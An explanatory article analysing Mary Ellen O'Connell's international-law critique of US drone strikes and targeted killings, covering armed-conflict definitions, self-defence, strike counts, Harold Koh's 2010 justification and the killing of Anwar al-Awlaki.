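# Mary Ellen O'Connell's critique of US legal justifications for targeted killing

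## The US killing programme and the law that applies to it

Targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a selected person who is not in its custody. The United States has killed people this way outside war zones since November 2002, mostly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and mostly with missiles fired from drones. The Bush and Obama administrations both maintained that the strikes were lawful. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law at the University of Notre Dame, has argued since the first strike that they were unlawful. In her view, terrorism is a crime, and away from a battlefield a government may kill a suspected criminal only to save someone from immediate danger.

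Mary Ellen O'Connell is the Robert and Marion Short Professor at Notre Dame Law School and has worked as a professional military educator for the US Department of Defense, according to her faculty page, *Mary Ellen O'Connell*. She held the military post at the George C. Marshall European Center for Security Studies in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, Germany, according to *Combatants and the Commander-in-Chief*, an event notice from the Center on Law and Security. From 2005 to 2010 she also chaired the Committee on the Use of Force of the International Law Association, a society of international lawyers. During those years the committee worked on defining armed conflict, and much of her case depends on that definition.

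O'Connell supports some uses of military force, including some drone strikes. A Los Angeles Times profile from October 2012, *In legal battle against drone strikes, she's on the front lines*, reports that she praised the Navy raid that killed Osama bin Laden and supported drone strikes on enemy fighters in Afghanistan. In *Lawful Use of Combat Drones*, O'Connell (2010) told a congressional subcommittee that drones spare pilots' lives and can protect civilians better than high-altitude bombing or long-range artillery. She argued that "remote weapons systems belong on the battlefield" and that the United States was using them elsewhere. So she objects to where the United States kills people and on what authority, and her objection would apply equally to a missile fired from a ship.

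### Three bodies of law

The law on resort to force governs whether a state may use its military on another state's territory. Its main text is the 1945 Charter of the United Nations. Article 2(4) forbids members "the threat or use of force" against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". O'Connell (2010), in *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones*, calls this perhaps the most important rule in international law.

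The UN Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force. The Security Council may authorise force to restore peace, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", though only until the Council has taken the measures needed. A state that relies on Article 51 must report its action to the Council immediately. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has held that defensive force must also be necessary and proportionate. The Charter does not mention these two conditions, which come from custom, the settled practice that states accept as law.

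A government may also invite another state to intervene, as governments facing rebellion often do. O'Connell argues that the invited state may use only as much force as the inviting government could lawfully use itself.

O'Connell accepts that the United States had a sound basis for fighting in Afghanistan. She explains in *The International Law of Drones* (O'Connell, 2010) that the United States held the Taliban government legally responsible for al-Qaeda in 2001 and therefore had a right of self-defence on Afghan soil. She says this right ended in 2002, when an assembly of prominent Afghans chose Hamid Karzai as leader. Foreign forces then stayed at Karzai's invitation to help put down an insurrection, but his invitation covered only Afghanistan.

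Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict determines who may be killed in it. Its rules come from the Hague and Geneva Conventions, the later protocols to the Geneva Conventions, and custom. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants, but civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". That wording comes from a 1977 protocol that the United States never ratified, but the basic distinction between combatants and civilians binds every state as custom. An attack that kills bystanders can still be lawful if the expected loss is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

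Fighters who follow these rules have the combatant's privilege, which means no court may try them for killing the enemy. O'Connell points out that the privilege belongs to members of the armed forces, and that CIA officers, who have carried out many of the strikes, are civilians.

In peacetime, human rights law limits when officials may kill. The central provision is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty to which the United States is a party: "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The article does not define "arbitrarily", so O'Connell takes its peacetime meaning from two other texts. The UN's Basic Principles on police use of firearms (1990) allow officers to kill on purpose only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights required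 that a killing by the state be "absolutely necessary" to defend people from unlawful violence. Neither text binds the United States as a treaty would, but O'Connell also notes that police forces around the world have adopted the Basic Principles, which is better evidence that the standard is general.

The right to life still applies in wartime, but the International Court of Justice held in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the law of armed conflict determines whether a death in war counts as arbitrary. A missile strike that would be murder in a peaceful city may be lawful in a battle, so its legality depends on whether an armed conflict exists. O'Connell treats this as a question of fact that depends on whether organised groups are fighting each other with some intensity, not on what a president declares.

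A strike must comply with each of these bodies of law that applies to it. A state with a valid claim of self-defence still may not bomb a crowded market to kill one man, and the host government's consent does not make every killing in its territory lawful.

### Absolute and reasonable necessity

In her 2012 paper *The Right to Life in War and Peace*, O'Connell summarises the two standards for killing as "absolute necessity in peace or reasonable necessity in armed conflict".

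She illustrates the difference with a rescue at sea. In April 2009 Somali pirates were holding an American captain, Richard Phillips, hostage in a small boat. The US Navy officer in charge judged that Phillips's life was in immediate danger, and Navy snipers shot three pirates dead. This was a case of absolute necessity because there was an immediate threat to life and nothing short of killing would end it. If the three men had instead been enemy fighters resting in a camp on a battlefield, the Navy could have fired a missile at them without warning, even though they were threatening nobody at that moment, and the law would have tolerated some risk to people nearby.

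The snipers were servicemen working under what amount to police rules. For O'Connell the situation fixes the standard, whoever pulls the trigger.

The same example explains why she thinks drones, as the United States arms them, cannot meet the peacetime standard. The crew has no way to call on a suspect to surrender, and police may not use missiles and bombs. She argues that police may lawfully use a drone only for surveillance until it is fitted with a weapon suited to police work. "Reasonable necessity" is her own label for the wartime rule, and the treaties do not use it.

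### The strikes from 2002 to 2013

For most of the two decades before September 2001, the United States officially opposed targeted killing. President Reagan signed an executive order in 1981 that in effect banned it. When Israeli commandos killed the Palestinian leader Khalil al-Wazir in Tunis in 1988, the United States chose not to veto a Security Council resolution condemning Israel. In July 2001 Martin Indyk, the US ambassador to Israel, said on Israeli television about Israel's killing of Palestinian suspects, "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that."

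O'Connell (2010), in *The Choice of Law Against Terrorism*, uses the killing in Tunis and Indyk's statement to show that the United States used to treat terrorism as crime. She concedes in her footnotes that the record is somewhat mixed. The United States bombed Libya in 1986 after Libyan agents attacked a Berlin disco popular with American troops, and justified the raid as self-defence. In 1998, after the attacks on its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, it bombed sites in Sudan and Afghanistan. O'Connell writes that President Clinton authorised the CIA to kill bin Laden covertly that year, but the Los Angeles Times reports that CIA officials believed they lacked the authority. Still, Indyk was condemning the deliberate killing of selected suspects, a practice the CIA adopted sixteen months later.

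The United States first used armed drones in October 2001, over Afghanistan. On 3 November 2002, the CIA made the first strike outside a war zone, hitting a car in Yemen. Strikes in Pakistan began in 2004 and stayed rare until 2008. In Somalia, American forces began hunting suspects around the end of 2006, at first from helicopter gunships.

The best-known count of drone strikes in Pakistan comes from the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. Peter Bergen (2013), its director of national security studies, gave the Senate the yearly figures in *Drone Wars*: 36 strikes in 2008, 54 in 2009, a peak of 122 in 2010, then 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. He attributed the fall partly to pressure from the State Department and Congress, and partly to Pakistan evicting CIA drones from a base after a NATO air strike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers.

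The Yemen campaign grew as the one in Pakistan shrank. Bergen found no reported drone strikes in Yemen between 2002 and Obama's inauguration, and at least 46 in 2012 alone. Not every attack used a drone. According to O'Connell, President Ali Abdullah Saleh preferred jets and ship-launched cruise missiles, because Yemen had no drones and he wanted to pass the attacks off as his own. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that keeps its own tally, reports that in Obama's first strike there, American commanders aimed at al-Qaeda but hit a tribe with cluster munitions, killing 55 people, including 21 children.

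The targets changed as well. From 2008 the United States also attacked people it could not name, because their behaviour looked suspicious. Officials call these attacks "signature strikes". They do not easily fit the definition of targeted killing that O'Connell borrows from Nils Melzer, a former legal adviser to the Red Cross, which requires "individually selected persons". Bergen calculated that about a third of the strikes in Pakistan under Bush killed a militant leader, against fewer than 13 percent under Obama. He counted 2,003 to 3,321 people killed there by mid-April 2013, of whom 55 were leaders.

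The published totals differ by source and by cut-off date:

| Source | Counted up to | Pakistan, Bush | Pakistan, Obama | Yemen, Bush | Yemen, Obama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, from independent trackers | October 2012 | 46 | 284 | 1 | 49 |
| Bergen, from New America's data | mid-April 2013 | 48 | 307 | 1 | at least 46 in 2012 alone |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | end of 2013 | 51 | 330 | not given | not given |
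| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | end of 2016 | not given | 373 | not given | 158–178 |

The trackers relied largely on press reports because the government published no figures until July 2016. Their counts for Pakistan are close, and by any of them Obama ordered at least six times as many strikes there as Bush. The Yemen figures are less consistent. A total of 49 strikes by October 2012 is hard to reconcile with at least 46 in 2012 alone, unless nearly all of the 49 took place that year. The Bureau's much higher number runs to the end of Obama's presidency and includes attacks by other aircraft and by cruise missile.

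When the US government released its own figures, they were close to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of strikes but far below its count of civilian deaths. The government acknowledged 473 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya between 2009 and 2015. The Bureau counted 563 in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia over Obama's two terms, or 508 without the 55 strikes of 2016. The government acknowledged between 64 and 116 civilian deaths, while the Bureau's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) gave a range of 380 to 801.

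American officials have justified the strikes by arguing that the United States is in a continuing armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and may therefore kill their fighters under the rules of war. John Brennan, Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, made this argument in a 2012 speech quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Officials have also claimed a right of national self-defence, which does not require an existing armed conflict.

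## O'Connell's case for criminal law over the law of war

Both of the government's justifications treat terrorism suspects as military enemies. In *The Choice of Law Against Terrorism*, O'Connell argues that the law does not leave this classification to the government. Her first example is Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian who allegedly tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit on 25 December 2009. Police arrested him at once, and prosecutors charged him within days. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins wanted the government to hold him as an enemy combatant instead, and critics of the charges complained that a criminal suspect could have a lawyer present during questioning. O'Connell thinks the senators were treating a settled legal question as a policy choice.

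"Choice of law" is the legal term for deciding which body of rules governs a case when more than one could. O'Connell compares the Detroit case to a contract between a seller in Indiana and a buyer in Provence. Nobody would expect the US or French president to choose the governing law, because international law already points to a UN convention on the sale of goods that both countries have joined. She argues that international law also determines whether wartime or peacetime rules apply to a terrorism suspect, and that for most suspects it points to the ordinary criminal law of the United States, Pakistan or Yemen.

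The comparison is a good argument against presidential discretion, but it does not show which law applies. The sales convention defines the contracts it covers, whereas no treaty gives a general definition of armed conflict. Before 1945 a government could create a legal state of war by declaring one, even if there was no fighting. O'Connell argues that the UN Charter ended this and that the existence of an armed conflict now depends only on the facts of the fighting, so her case needs a definition of armed conflict.

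### What counts as an armed conflict

O'Connell takes her definition from the International Law Association's *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010). She chaired the committee that wrote it, so it is not independent support for her article, although the other members included lawyers from a dozen other countries. The committee examined treaties, court decisions and the behaviour of states from 1945 to 2010, and concluded that every armed conflict involves at least organised armed groups and fighting of some intensity between them. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used much the same test in the *Tadić* case in 1995.

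An organised group has a command structure and can recruit, train and supply its members. Intensity depends on factors such as the weapons used, the length of the fighting and the number of casualties, and a high level of one factor can make up for a low level of another. The smallest armed conflict the committee found was a battle of about thirty hours between Argentine troops and militants. By contrast, when North and South Korean vessels exchanged fire for 21 minutes in 2002, killing four sailors, the clash was treated as an "incident". After gunmen killed 174 people in Mumbai in 2008, India and Pakistan put suspects on trial.

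Under this definition, a single terrorist attack does not start an armed conflict, however many people it kills. O'Connell accepts that the attacks of 11 September 2001 qualified as an armed attack under Article 51, but she dates the armed conflict from October, when American and British forces struck back in Afghanistan. Britain and France took a similar view of terrorism when they joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Britain declared that "armed conflict" does not mean ordinary crimes, "including acts of terrorism whether concerted or in isolation".

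O'Connell accepts that terrorism can become an armed conflict if attacks and responses are constant enough, so her disagreement with the US government is partly one of degree. She cites a 2006 decision in which Israel's Supreme Court found a "continuous state of armed conflict" with several Palestinian groups. The US government's theory requires treating attacks in several countries, years apart, as one conflict. By contrast, the International Law Association committee quoted the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, which had concluded that sporadic bombings by terrorist networks around the world do not amount to an armed conflict. This is respectable authority for O'Connell's view, but it does not bind any government.

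She also concedes that people can disagree about how intense the fighting is, and that its intensity may rise and fall. She argues that in doubtful cases states must follow peacetime law, because the ban on force and the right to life are the general rules and war is the exception. The inference is reasonable, but she cites no treaty or judgment for it. Her footnote refers to a paper by Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor who defends targeted killing but admits that much of the world rejects the American position.

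### Where fighters may kill

O'Connell holds that even during an armed conflict, the combatant's privilege applies only in the zone of fighting. She bases this limit partly on the law on resort to force, which requires defensive force to be necessary and proportionate, so a state may not attack its enemy wherever it finds him. She also bases it on the law of armed conflict, which she reads as forbidding a soldier to kill "someone away from the combat, who may be captured".

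Her best arguments for the limit are about consistency. If taking part in a distant war made a person a target anywhere, CIA staff who help run the drone programme from Virginia would be targets there. The United States rejects this and maintains that there are no hostilities on its soil. By late 2009, fighting in Iraq had declined so far that American troops there were following rules like those of a police force. O'Connell asks how the United States could use battlefield rules in Yemen but not in Iraq.

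O'Connell's geographic limit has less legal support than her definition of armed conflict. The committee she chaired did only preliminary research on geography and called the subject complex. It observed that states rarely recognise an armed conflict beyond the area of intense fighting. It also quoted Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer and later a judge of the International Court of Justice, who wrote that a state may not assume it is free to attack its adversary everywhere. But Greenwood would let a state widen the area of operations when self-defence requires it, so his rule depends on necessity and sets no fixed boundary. Scholars who defend the strikes also dispute O'Connell's boundary.

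O'Connell also supports this conclusion with guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross issued in 2009. The committee advised that people with a continuous fighting role in an armed group are lawful targets even between battles. O'Connell reads the same guidance as forbidding a state to kill such a person under battlefield rules in a place that is at peace. On that view, an al-Qaeda fighter who leaves Afghanistan remains an enemy, but the police standard protects him once he is far from the fighting.

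### Self-defence and the responsible state

O'Connell argues that, without an existing armed conflict, a state may strike abroad in self-defence only on the territory of a state that is legally responsible for a significant armed attack. She relies mainly on three judgments of the International Court of Justice.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), as O'Connell reads it, the Court held that low-level shipments of weapons to rebels did not amount to an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court found that a series of incidents that the United States blamed on Iran did not amount to an armed attack "even taken cumulatively". O'Connell concludes that sporadic violence does not trigger the right of self-defence. The judgments do support a high threshold, but the phrase about taking incidents cumulatively leaves open whether a graver series of attacks could meet it.

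The closest case is *Congo v. Uganda* (2005). Armed groups based in Congo had raided Uganda for years, and Uganda sent troops across the border. The Court found that Uganda had violated the ban on force. O'Connell concludes that because Congo did not control the groups, Uganda had no right to attack them on Congolese soil, even though Congo had failed to stop them. If she is right, the judgment undermines the claim that a state may use force against a group on another state's territory when the other state is "unable or unwilling" to stop the group.

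The passage O'Connell quotes deals with a narrower question. Uganda had complained that Congo tolerated the rebels, and the Court found that Congo's inaction was not toleration because neither government had been able to end the rebels' activities. She also acknowledges that the Court did not decide what a state may do about "large-scale attacks by irregular forces". The raids on Uganda killed dozens of people, while the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. In 2012 O'Connell suggested that the Court was presumably thinking of groups that govern territory, as the Taliban did. This is her conjecture, and her scholarly opponents read the case differently.

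O'Connell's view became stricter over time. In *To Kill or Capture Suspects in the Global War on Terror* (2003), she wrote that if a state is "unable or unwilling to stop attacks originating from its territory", the victim may be entitled to take "lesser measures than self-defense". By 2010, after the Congo judgment, she was arguing that a state's failure to stop militants gives its neighbour no right to cross the border and attack them.

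### Yemen, Afghanistan and the bin Laden raid

On 3 November 2002, the CIA fired missiles at a car in Yemen, killing all six people in it. American officials described one as a suspected al-Qaeda lieutenant. Another was a 23-year-old American from Lackawanna, New York. The CIA carried out the strike from Djibouti because the Air Force, which operated the drones at the time, had doubts about its legality. Within moments CIA agents arrived by helicopter and took DNA samples from the dead.

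Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, defended the strike on television as part of "a new kind of war" that required "different battlefields". O'Connell argues that officials cannot create a battlefield by announcing one. Yemen's authorities considered their civil war to have ended in 1994. After al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer USS Cole in a Yemeni port in 2000, the FBI worked with local authorities to solve the case, and conditions had changed little by the time of the strike. Without organised groups fighting each other, she argues, there was clearly no armed conflict, combat zone or combatant's privilege. In her view, the United States also had no right of self-defence on Yemeni soil, because it never argued that Yemen was responsible for the 11 September attacks.

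The remaining possible justification is Yemen's consent. President Saleh knew of the operation and may have agreed to it. O'Connell questions whether knowledge amounts to consent, and in her view even real consent would not have made the strike lawful, since Yemen's own forces could not lawfully have killed the men this way. She concludes that peacetime law required an attempt to arrest them. Asma Jahangir, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". The United States replied that it had acted lawfully under the law of armed conflict, which assumes that this law applied, a point O'Connell disputes.

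Other governments' reactions are weaker evidence for her. In 2003 O'Connell found no press reports of any government protesting the Yemen strike. She suspected that many had given the United States the benefit of the doubt because of Yemen's consent and the lawlessness there. She reasonably argued that their silence about one strike did not mean they accepted a policy of killing suspects anywhere. But in 2010 she wrote that most states regarded the strike as unlawful, and supported this with a quotation from Anderson about "the international law community", which refers to international lawyers, not governments.

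The CIA had already used a drone to fire on suspected al-Qaeda leaders on 4 February 2002, when it attacked three men at the Zhawar Kili caves in Afghanistan. O'Connell considered that killing arguably lawful. The Taliban had shared money with al-Qaeda and fought beside it, which made Afghanistan responsible for al-Qaeda's attacks, and an armed conflict had been under way since 7 October 2001. American forces could therefore kill, without warning, suspected members who did not surrender. She still had doubts about the CIA's role, because people who operate a drone from far away hardly carry their weapons openly, as the law requires of irregular fighters. She also thought a criminal investigation would have been the wiser response to the September attacks, even though the law allowed the United States to go to war.

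Osama bin Laden's death is harder to fit into her argument. In May 2011 US Navy commandos killed him in Abbottabad, a Pakistani town far from the Afghan fighting. O'Connell praised the raid, but the Los Angeles Times profile does not give her reasons. By her own rules, the combatant's privilege did not cover the killing, so it had to meet the peacetime standard of absolute necessity. A raid can meet that standard because commandos, unlike a drone crew, can accept a surrender. This would explain why she distinguishes the raid from a missile strike, but not what entitled American forces to enter Pakistan, for which she would normally require a separate justification.

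### What the Supreme Court decided in Hamdan

O'Connell also denies that the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed a worldwide armed conflict with al-Qaeda in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). Militia forces captured Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni, in Afghanistan in 2001 and handed him to the Americans, who took him to Guantánamo Bay and charged him with conspiracy before a special military commission.

O'Connell wrongly writes that the Court found these commissions unconstitutional. The majority held that the commission could not proceed because its structure and procedures violated the Geneva Conventions and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, an act of Congress. The Code required commissions to follow court-martial procedures as far as practicable, yet the commission's rules allowed officials to exclude Hamdan from parts of his trial. The Conventions mattered because Congress had authorised such commissions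 only if they complied with the law of war. The International Law Association's report contains the same mistake.

Her claim that the Court did not find a worldwide armed conflict is stronger. The government had argued that the Conventions did not cover Hamdan because its conflict with al-Qaeda was separate from its war with the Taliban. The justices wrote that they "need not decide the merits of this argument", because Common Article 3 protected him in any event. That article sets minimum standards for any "conflict not of an international character" on the territory of a state that has joined the Conventions. Hamdan was captured in Afghanistan, so the Court had no reason to consider whether the United States was also at war in Yemen or Pakistan.

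But O'Connell understates how much *Hamdan* helps the government. In her account, the Court merely accepted the Bush administration's assertion of a "non-international armed conflict" with al-Qaeda. The administration had actually argued that the conflict was international in scope, so that Common Article 3 would not apply. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and held the article "applicable here", which put the conflict with al-Qaeda in the non-international category, at least for a man captured in Afghanistan. Government lawyers could fairly cite the ruling for the existence of an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, but not for its extension to countries where there was no fighting.

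### Whether policing works better

O'Connell argues that policing is both more effective and more lawful than military force. She reasons that force that cannot achieve its defensive purpose is unnecessary and therefore illegal. She cites Britain's success against the Irish Republican Army and Spain's after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. She also quotes the US attorney general, Eric Holder, who counted more than 300 convictions on terrorism-related charges under Bush. She contrasts these cases with the August 2009 drone strike that killed Baitullah Mehsud, a Pakistani Taliban leader. By her count, the strike killed eleven other people, and Mehsud's followers soon regrouped under two new leaders.

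Her statistical evidence comes from *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki 2008), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Jones and Libicki identified 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006, of which 268 had ended. Of those 268, 43 percent ended mainly because they joined the political process, 40 percent because of local police and intelligence work, 10 percent because they achieved victory, and only 7 percent because of military force.

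These percentages do not show that arresting suspects works better than killing them. Jones and Libicki put a group in the policing category if local police or intelligence agencies had "arrested or killed key members", so the 40 percent includes killings. The figures are also shares of all endings, not success rates. If governments send armies mainly against groups that the police cannot handle, military force will look less effective than it is.

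The study's results for groups engaged in insurgency further limit its support for O'Connell's argument. According to a RAND news release reposted as *'Terrorists' Easily Transition into Politicians (and Other Lessons)*, nearly half of these groups ended by negotiating a settlement, 25 percent won, and 19 percent suffered military defeat. Military defeat was nearly three times as common as among terrorist groups in general. These figures are more relevant to the Taliban factions that fought Pakistan's army for control of territory in 2009. They don't make a strong case for military force either, since insurgents won more often than armies defeated them. But these groups most often ended through negotiation, while O'Connell argues for arrest and trial.

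### Killing as a breach of a peremptory norm

In May 2012 O'Connell took her argument further at a workshop organised by Bernhard Koch of the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg. She argued that the United States was by now violating a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule that no state may set aside, even by treaty. The usual examples include the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. O'Connell took her list from an American judge, Abner Mikva, who had also included murder.

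By O'Connell's definition, a state's unlawful killing breaches a peremptory norm only when it is widespread and neither absolute necessity in peace nor reasonable necessity in armed conflict can justify it. She associated such killing with death squads, but argued that the description could also fit "the taking of 4400 lives over ten years far from armed conflict zones". The number was an upper estimate of everyone the strikes had killed, intentionally or not. She was not entirely consistent about how certain the violation was, writing in one place that the United States was "arguably" violating the norm and in another that enough people had died to establish a violation.

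States can change ordinary customary law through their behaviour, so if enough of them copied the American practice and accepted it as lawful, an ordinary customary rule against it might weaken. Only a new peremptory norm can change an existing one, and an agreement that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. If the rule against the strikes is peremptory, even an express treaty with Yemen or Pakistan could not legalise them.

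Some participants doubted that she needed the category of peremptory norms, noting that international lawyers disagree about parts of the doctrine. O'Connell replied that the lawyers agree that such norms exist and agree on Mikva's list. Her reply does not fully answer the objection, because lawyers can agree that murder is on the list and still disagree about whether a missile strike on a suspected al-Qaeda member is murder. To settle that, she has to show that there was no armed conflict where the strikes took place, so her argument from peremptory norms depends on the rest of her case.

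The philosopher Jeff McMahan said that O'Connell should keep legal and moral analysis separate. She answered that this is hardly possible in practice, because the people who negotiate treaties and pass laws bring their moral and religious commitments to that work.

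## The Obama administration's justifications and her replies

O'Connell first made her case against the Bush administration, whose officials spoke of a global war. The Obama administration gave no legal reasons of its own for the drone strikes until fourteen months into his presidency. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, had formally asked for them in October 2009, according to Inside Justice's *ASIL Keynote Highlight* (2010). Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, presented the administration's reasons on 25 March 2010 at the annual meeting of the American Society of International Law in Washington. Koh was a former dean of Yale Law School who had publicly criticised Bush's detention policies. His defence of drone strikes puzzled some liberal critics, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Obama advisor who had decried 'war on terror' now defends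 drones* (2013).

### Koh's case for the strikes

In *The Obama Administration and International Law*, Koh (2010) justified targeted killing by citing the country's inherent right of self-defence and an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and their associates, which he traced to the attacks of September 2001. He cited the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress had passed within days of the attacks, as the authority under American law.

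Koh did not make clear how his two grounds, armed conflict and self-defence, were related. He first joined them with "and", but later referred twice to a state in an armed conflict *or* acting in self-defence, and Inside Justice noticed that he paused before the first "or". Joined by "and", self-defence explains why the United States is at war, whereas "or" could allow it to justify a killing where there is no war. Anthony Dworkin, an analyst quoted in Opinio Juris' *Drone Warfare and the Koh Speech* (2010), complained that Koh had not said where one ground ended and the other began, or whether the armed conflict extended to Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen.

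Koh said that whether the United States would attack a particular person in a particular place depended on considerations including the imminence of the threat, the sovereignty of the other states involved, and those states' willingness and ability to suppress it. Any attack also had to spare civilians as the law of armed conflict requires. He did not explain how officials weighed these considerations or whether the law obliged them to.

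Koh then answered four objections. To critics who held that singling out an enemy leader breaks the laws of war, he replied that members of an armed group are belligerents and therefore lawful targets, and that aiming at one person spares others. To critics of drones, he replied that the rules on targeting do not change with the weapon. He said that a state in an armed conflict or acting in legitimate self-defence need not give its targets legal process before killing them. He also denied that the strikes broke the American ban on assassination, arguing that the lawful killing of an enemy leader is not assassination.

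Little of this addressed O'Connell's objection. Koh's answers about belligerents and legal process depend on an armed conflict or a valid claim of self-defence, and she denies that the United States had either in Yemen or Somalia. She accepts drones on a battlefield and would agree that soldiers need not offer an enemy fighter a trial. Her case does not rest on the American assassination ban.

Koh's historical example has the same limit. In 1943 American airmen tracked and shot down a plane carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the architect of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Koh said that the operation would be lawful today. O'Connell answered that the killing was controversial even then, and that John Paul Stevens, who took part in the operation and later joined the Supreme Court, had come to doubt its legality. She added that it would now conflict with the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions.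 This last point is weak, since she cites no article of the Conventions that forbids an attack on a serving admiral during a war between states. But the example helps Koh only on whether a state at war may target a particular enemy commander, not on whether the United States was at war in Yemen.

### O'Connell's question to Koh

O'Connell was in the audience. She praised Koh for setting out the administration's views, but said she understood him to be continuing the "Global War on Terror", and urged him to reconsider. She asked what definition of armed conflict permitted strikes in parts of Pakistan where there were no hostilities. She said her committee had found the definition in international law, and that it "would not support many policies" he had just called lawful.

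According to Inside Justice, Koh denied having said anything about a global war on terror. He said that he had read her work, that her question contained misstatements, and that he could not comment on many of its hypothetical facts. He then repeated his considerations about imminence, sovereignty and the host state's ability to act. O'Connell later wrote that he had provided no definition, and Inside Justice's account contains none. Without one, nobody could test his claim that an armed conflict existed beyond Afghanistan.

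O'Connell concluded that the administration had "changed the name of the conflict" but offered no new legal reason for killing people who had taken no part in the Afghan fighting. This is a little too harsh, because Koh's formula is narrower than an earlier claim that she herself describes. By her account, the Defense Department official Charles Allen claimed in 2002 that the United States could target al-Qaeda, "other international terrorists around the world" and their supporters. Koh's formula leaves out terrorists with no link to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. O'Connell replied that the Bush administration had in practice concentrated on those two groups.

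Koh narrowed the list of enemies without limiting where the United States could attack them. After leaving office, he again rejected a war "without geographic or temporal limits" in *How to End the Forever War* (Koh, 2013) and described a conflict with "a knowable enemy" that does not confine itself to one country. Identifying the enemy does not settle O'Connell's question of how much fighting there must be in a place before wartime rules apply there.

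She also argued that if membership of al-Qaeda were enough to make a person a target, the United States should be able to kill members in Germany, Britain, Canada or Australia, yet it claimed this right only in states with weak governments. A possible answer, based on Koh's considerations, is that a strike in Germany is unnecessary because the German police are willing and able to arrest a suspect. In 2012 O'Connell argued that such reasoning abandons the claim of wartime rights, because it makes the right to kill depend on how stable a country is. She found no basis for that in international law. Scholars who disagree with her find one in the claim that a state may act where the local government is "unable or unwilling".

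Her judgement of Koh became harsher between these two papers. In 2010 she wrote that he had "improved the U.S. position" by clarifying that the country was at war with people, not a concept, although she thought the change was more form than substance. In 2012 she wrote that the Obama version "actually weakens the already flimsy arguments" of Bush's lawyers. She now doubted that a war on terrorist groups was any easier to end than a war on terrorism, and she gave more weight to the absence of strikes in stable countries.

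That absence counts against Bush too, since he did not send drones to Germany either. But his lawyers had been more willing to accept what their theory implied. In 2006 Steven Bradbury, the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told Congress that the president could order targeted killings inside the United States. Applying the theory of a global war everywhere is at least consistent, so her later verdict has some merit.

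O'Connell thought a narrower argument was more plausible. Some people in Pakistan may have been taking a direct part in the fighting in Afghanistan, and the United States could have defended strikes on them as part of that conflict. She suspected that officials avoided this argument because it would not cover Yemen or Somalia and would stop applying even to Pakistan once American troops left Afghanistan.

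Kenneth Anderson, who welcomed Koh's speech, conceded part of O'Connell's case. He wrote on Opinio Juris that an armed conflict with a non-state group exists where there is sustained and intense fighting, which is one reason he preferred to justify some strikes as self-defence. On that view, the legality of a strike in a place without such fighting depends heavily on how imminent an attack must be before a state may act against it.

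### The killing of Anwar al-Awlaki

Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and radical Islamist preacher, had been in hiding in Yemen since 2007. In an NBC News report that the blog Bikers of America reposted, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, alleged that he was the external operations leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula and had directed the attempt to blow up the airliner bound for Detroit in 2009. The man who allegedly carried the bomb faced charges in a federal court, but PBS's *Leaked drone memo creates more questions than answers* reports that no judge or grand jury had charged or indicted al-Awlaki.

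The government kept its legal case for killing Anwar al-Awlaki secret. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, the Office of Legal Counsel had set out the case in a memorandum of about fifty pages in 2010. Eric Holder, the attorney general, did not publicly defend the policy until March 2012, five months after the killing. He argued that the government could constitutionally kill an American who posed an imminent threat of violent attack, and that the due process guaranteed by the Constitution did not have to take place in a court.

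Al-Awlaki's father had asked a federal court to forbid the killing while his son was still alive. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, another legal advocacy group, represented him. The court ruled that he lacked standing, meaning the legal right to bring the claim, so it did not decide whether the government could lawfully kill his son.

The CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command killed al-Awlaki in Yemen on 30 September 2011, after several failed attempts earlier that year. The strike also killed Samir Khan, another American, and two other men. According to O'Connell, a second strike two weeks later, at a restaurant, killed al-Awlaki's sixteen-year-old son, a seventeen-year-old nephew and several other people.

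O'Connell called the killing of al-Awlaki illegal on the day it happened. She said in a University of Notre Dame statement that the United States was not involved in any armed conflict in Yemen, so officials could kill only out of absolute necessity. A few days later she explained the standard to the university's student newspaper, The Observer, in *Professor calls killing of al-Qaeda leader 'illegal'*. She said a policeman may not kill a man because "in another week or month they might help another person" bomb an aeroplane. She also objected to the other deaths, since no rule of peacetime law tolerates killing bystanders. Police who are facing a hostage-taker, she pointed out, may not bomb him if his hostages would die too. In her view, officials should have arrested al-Awlaki and put him on trial.

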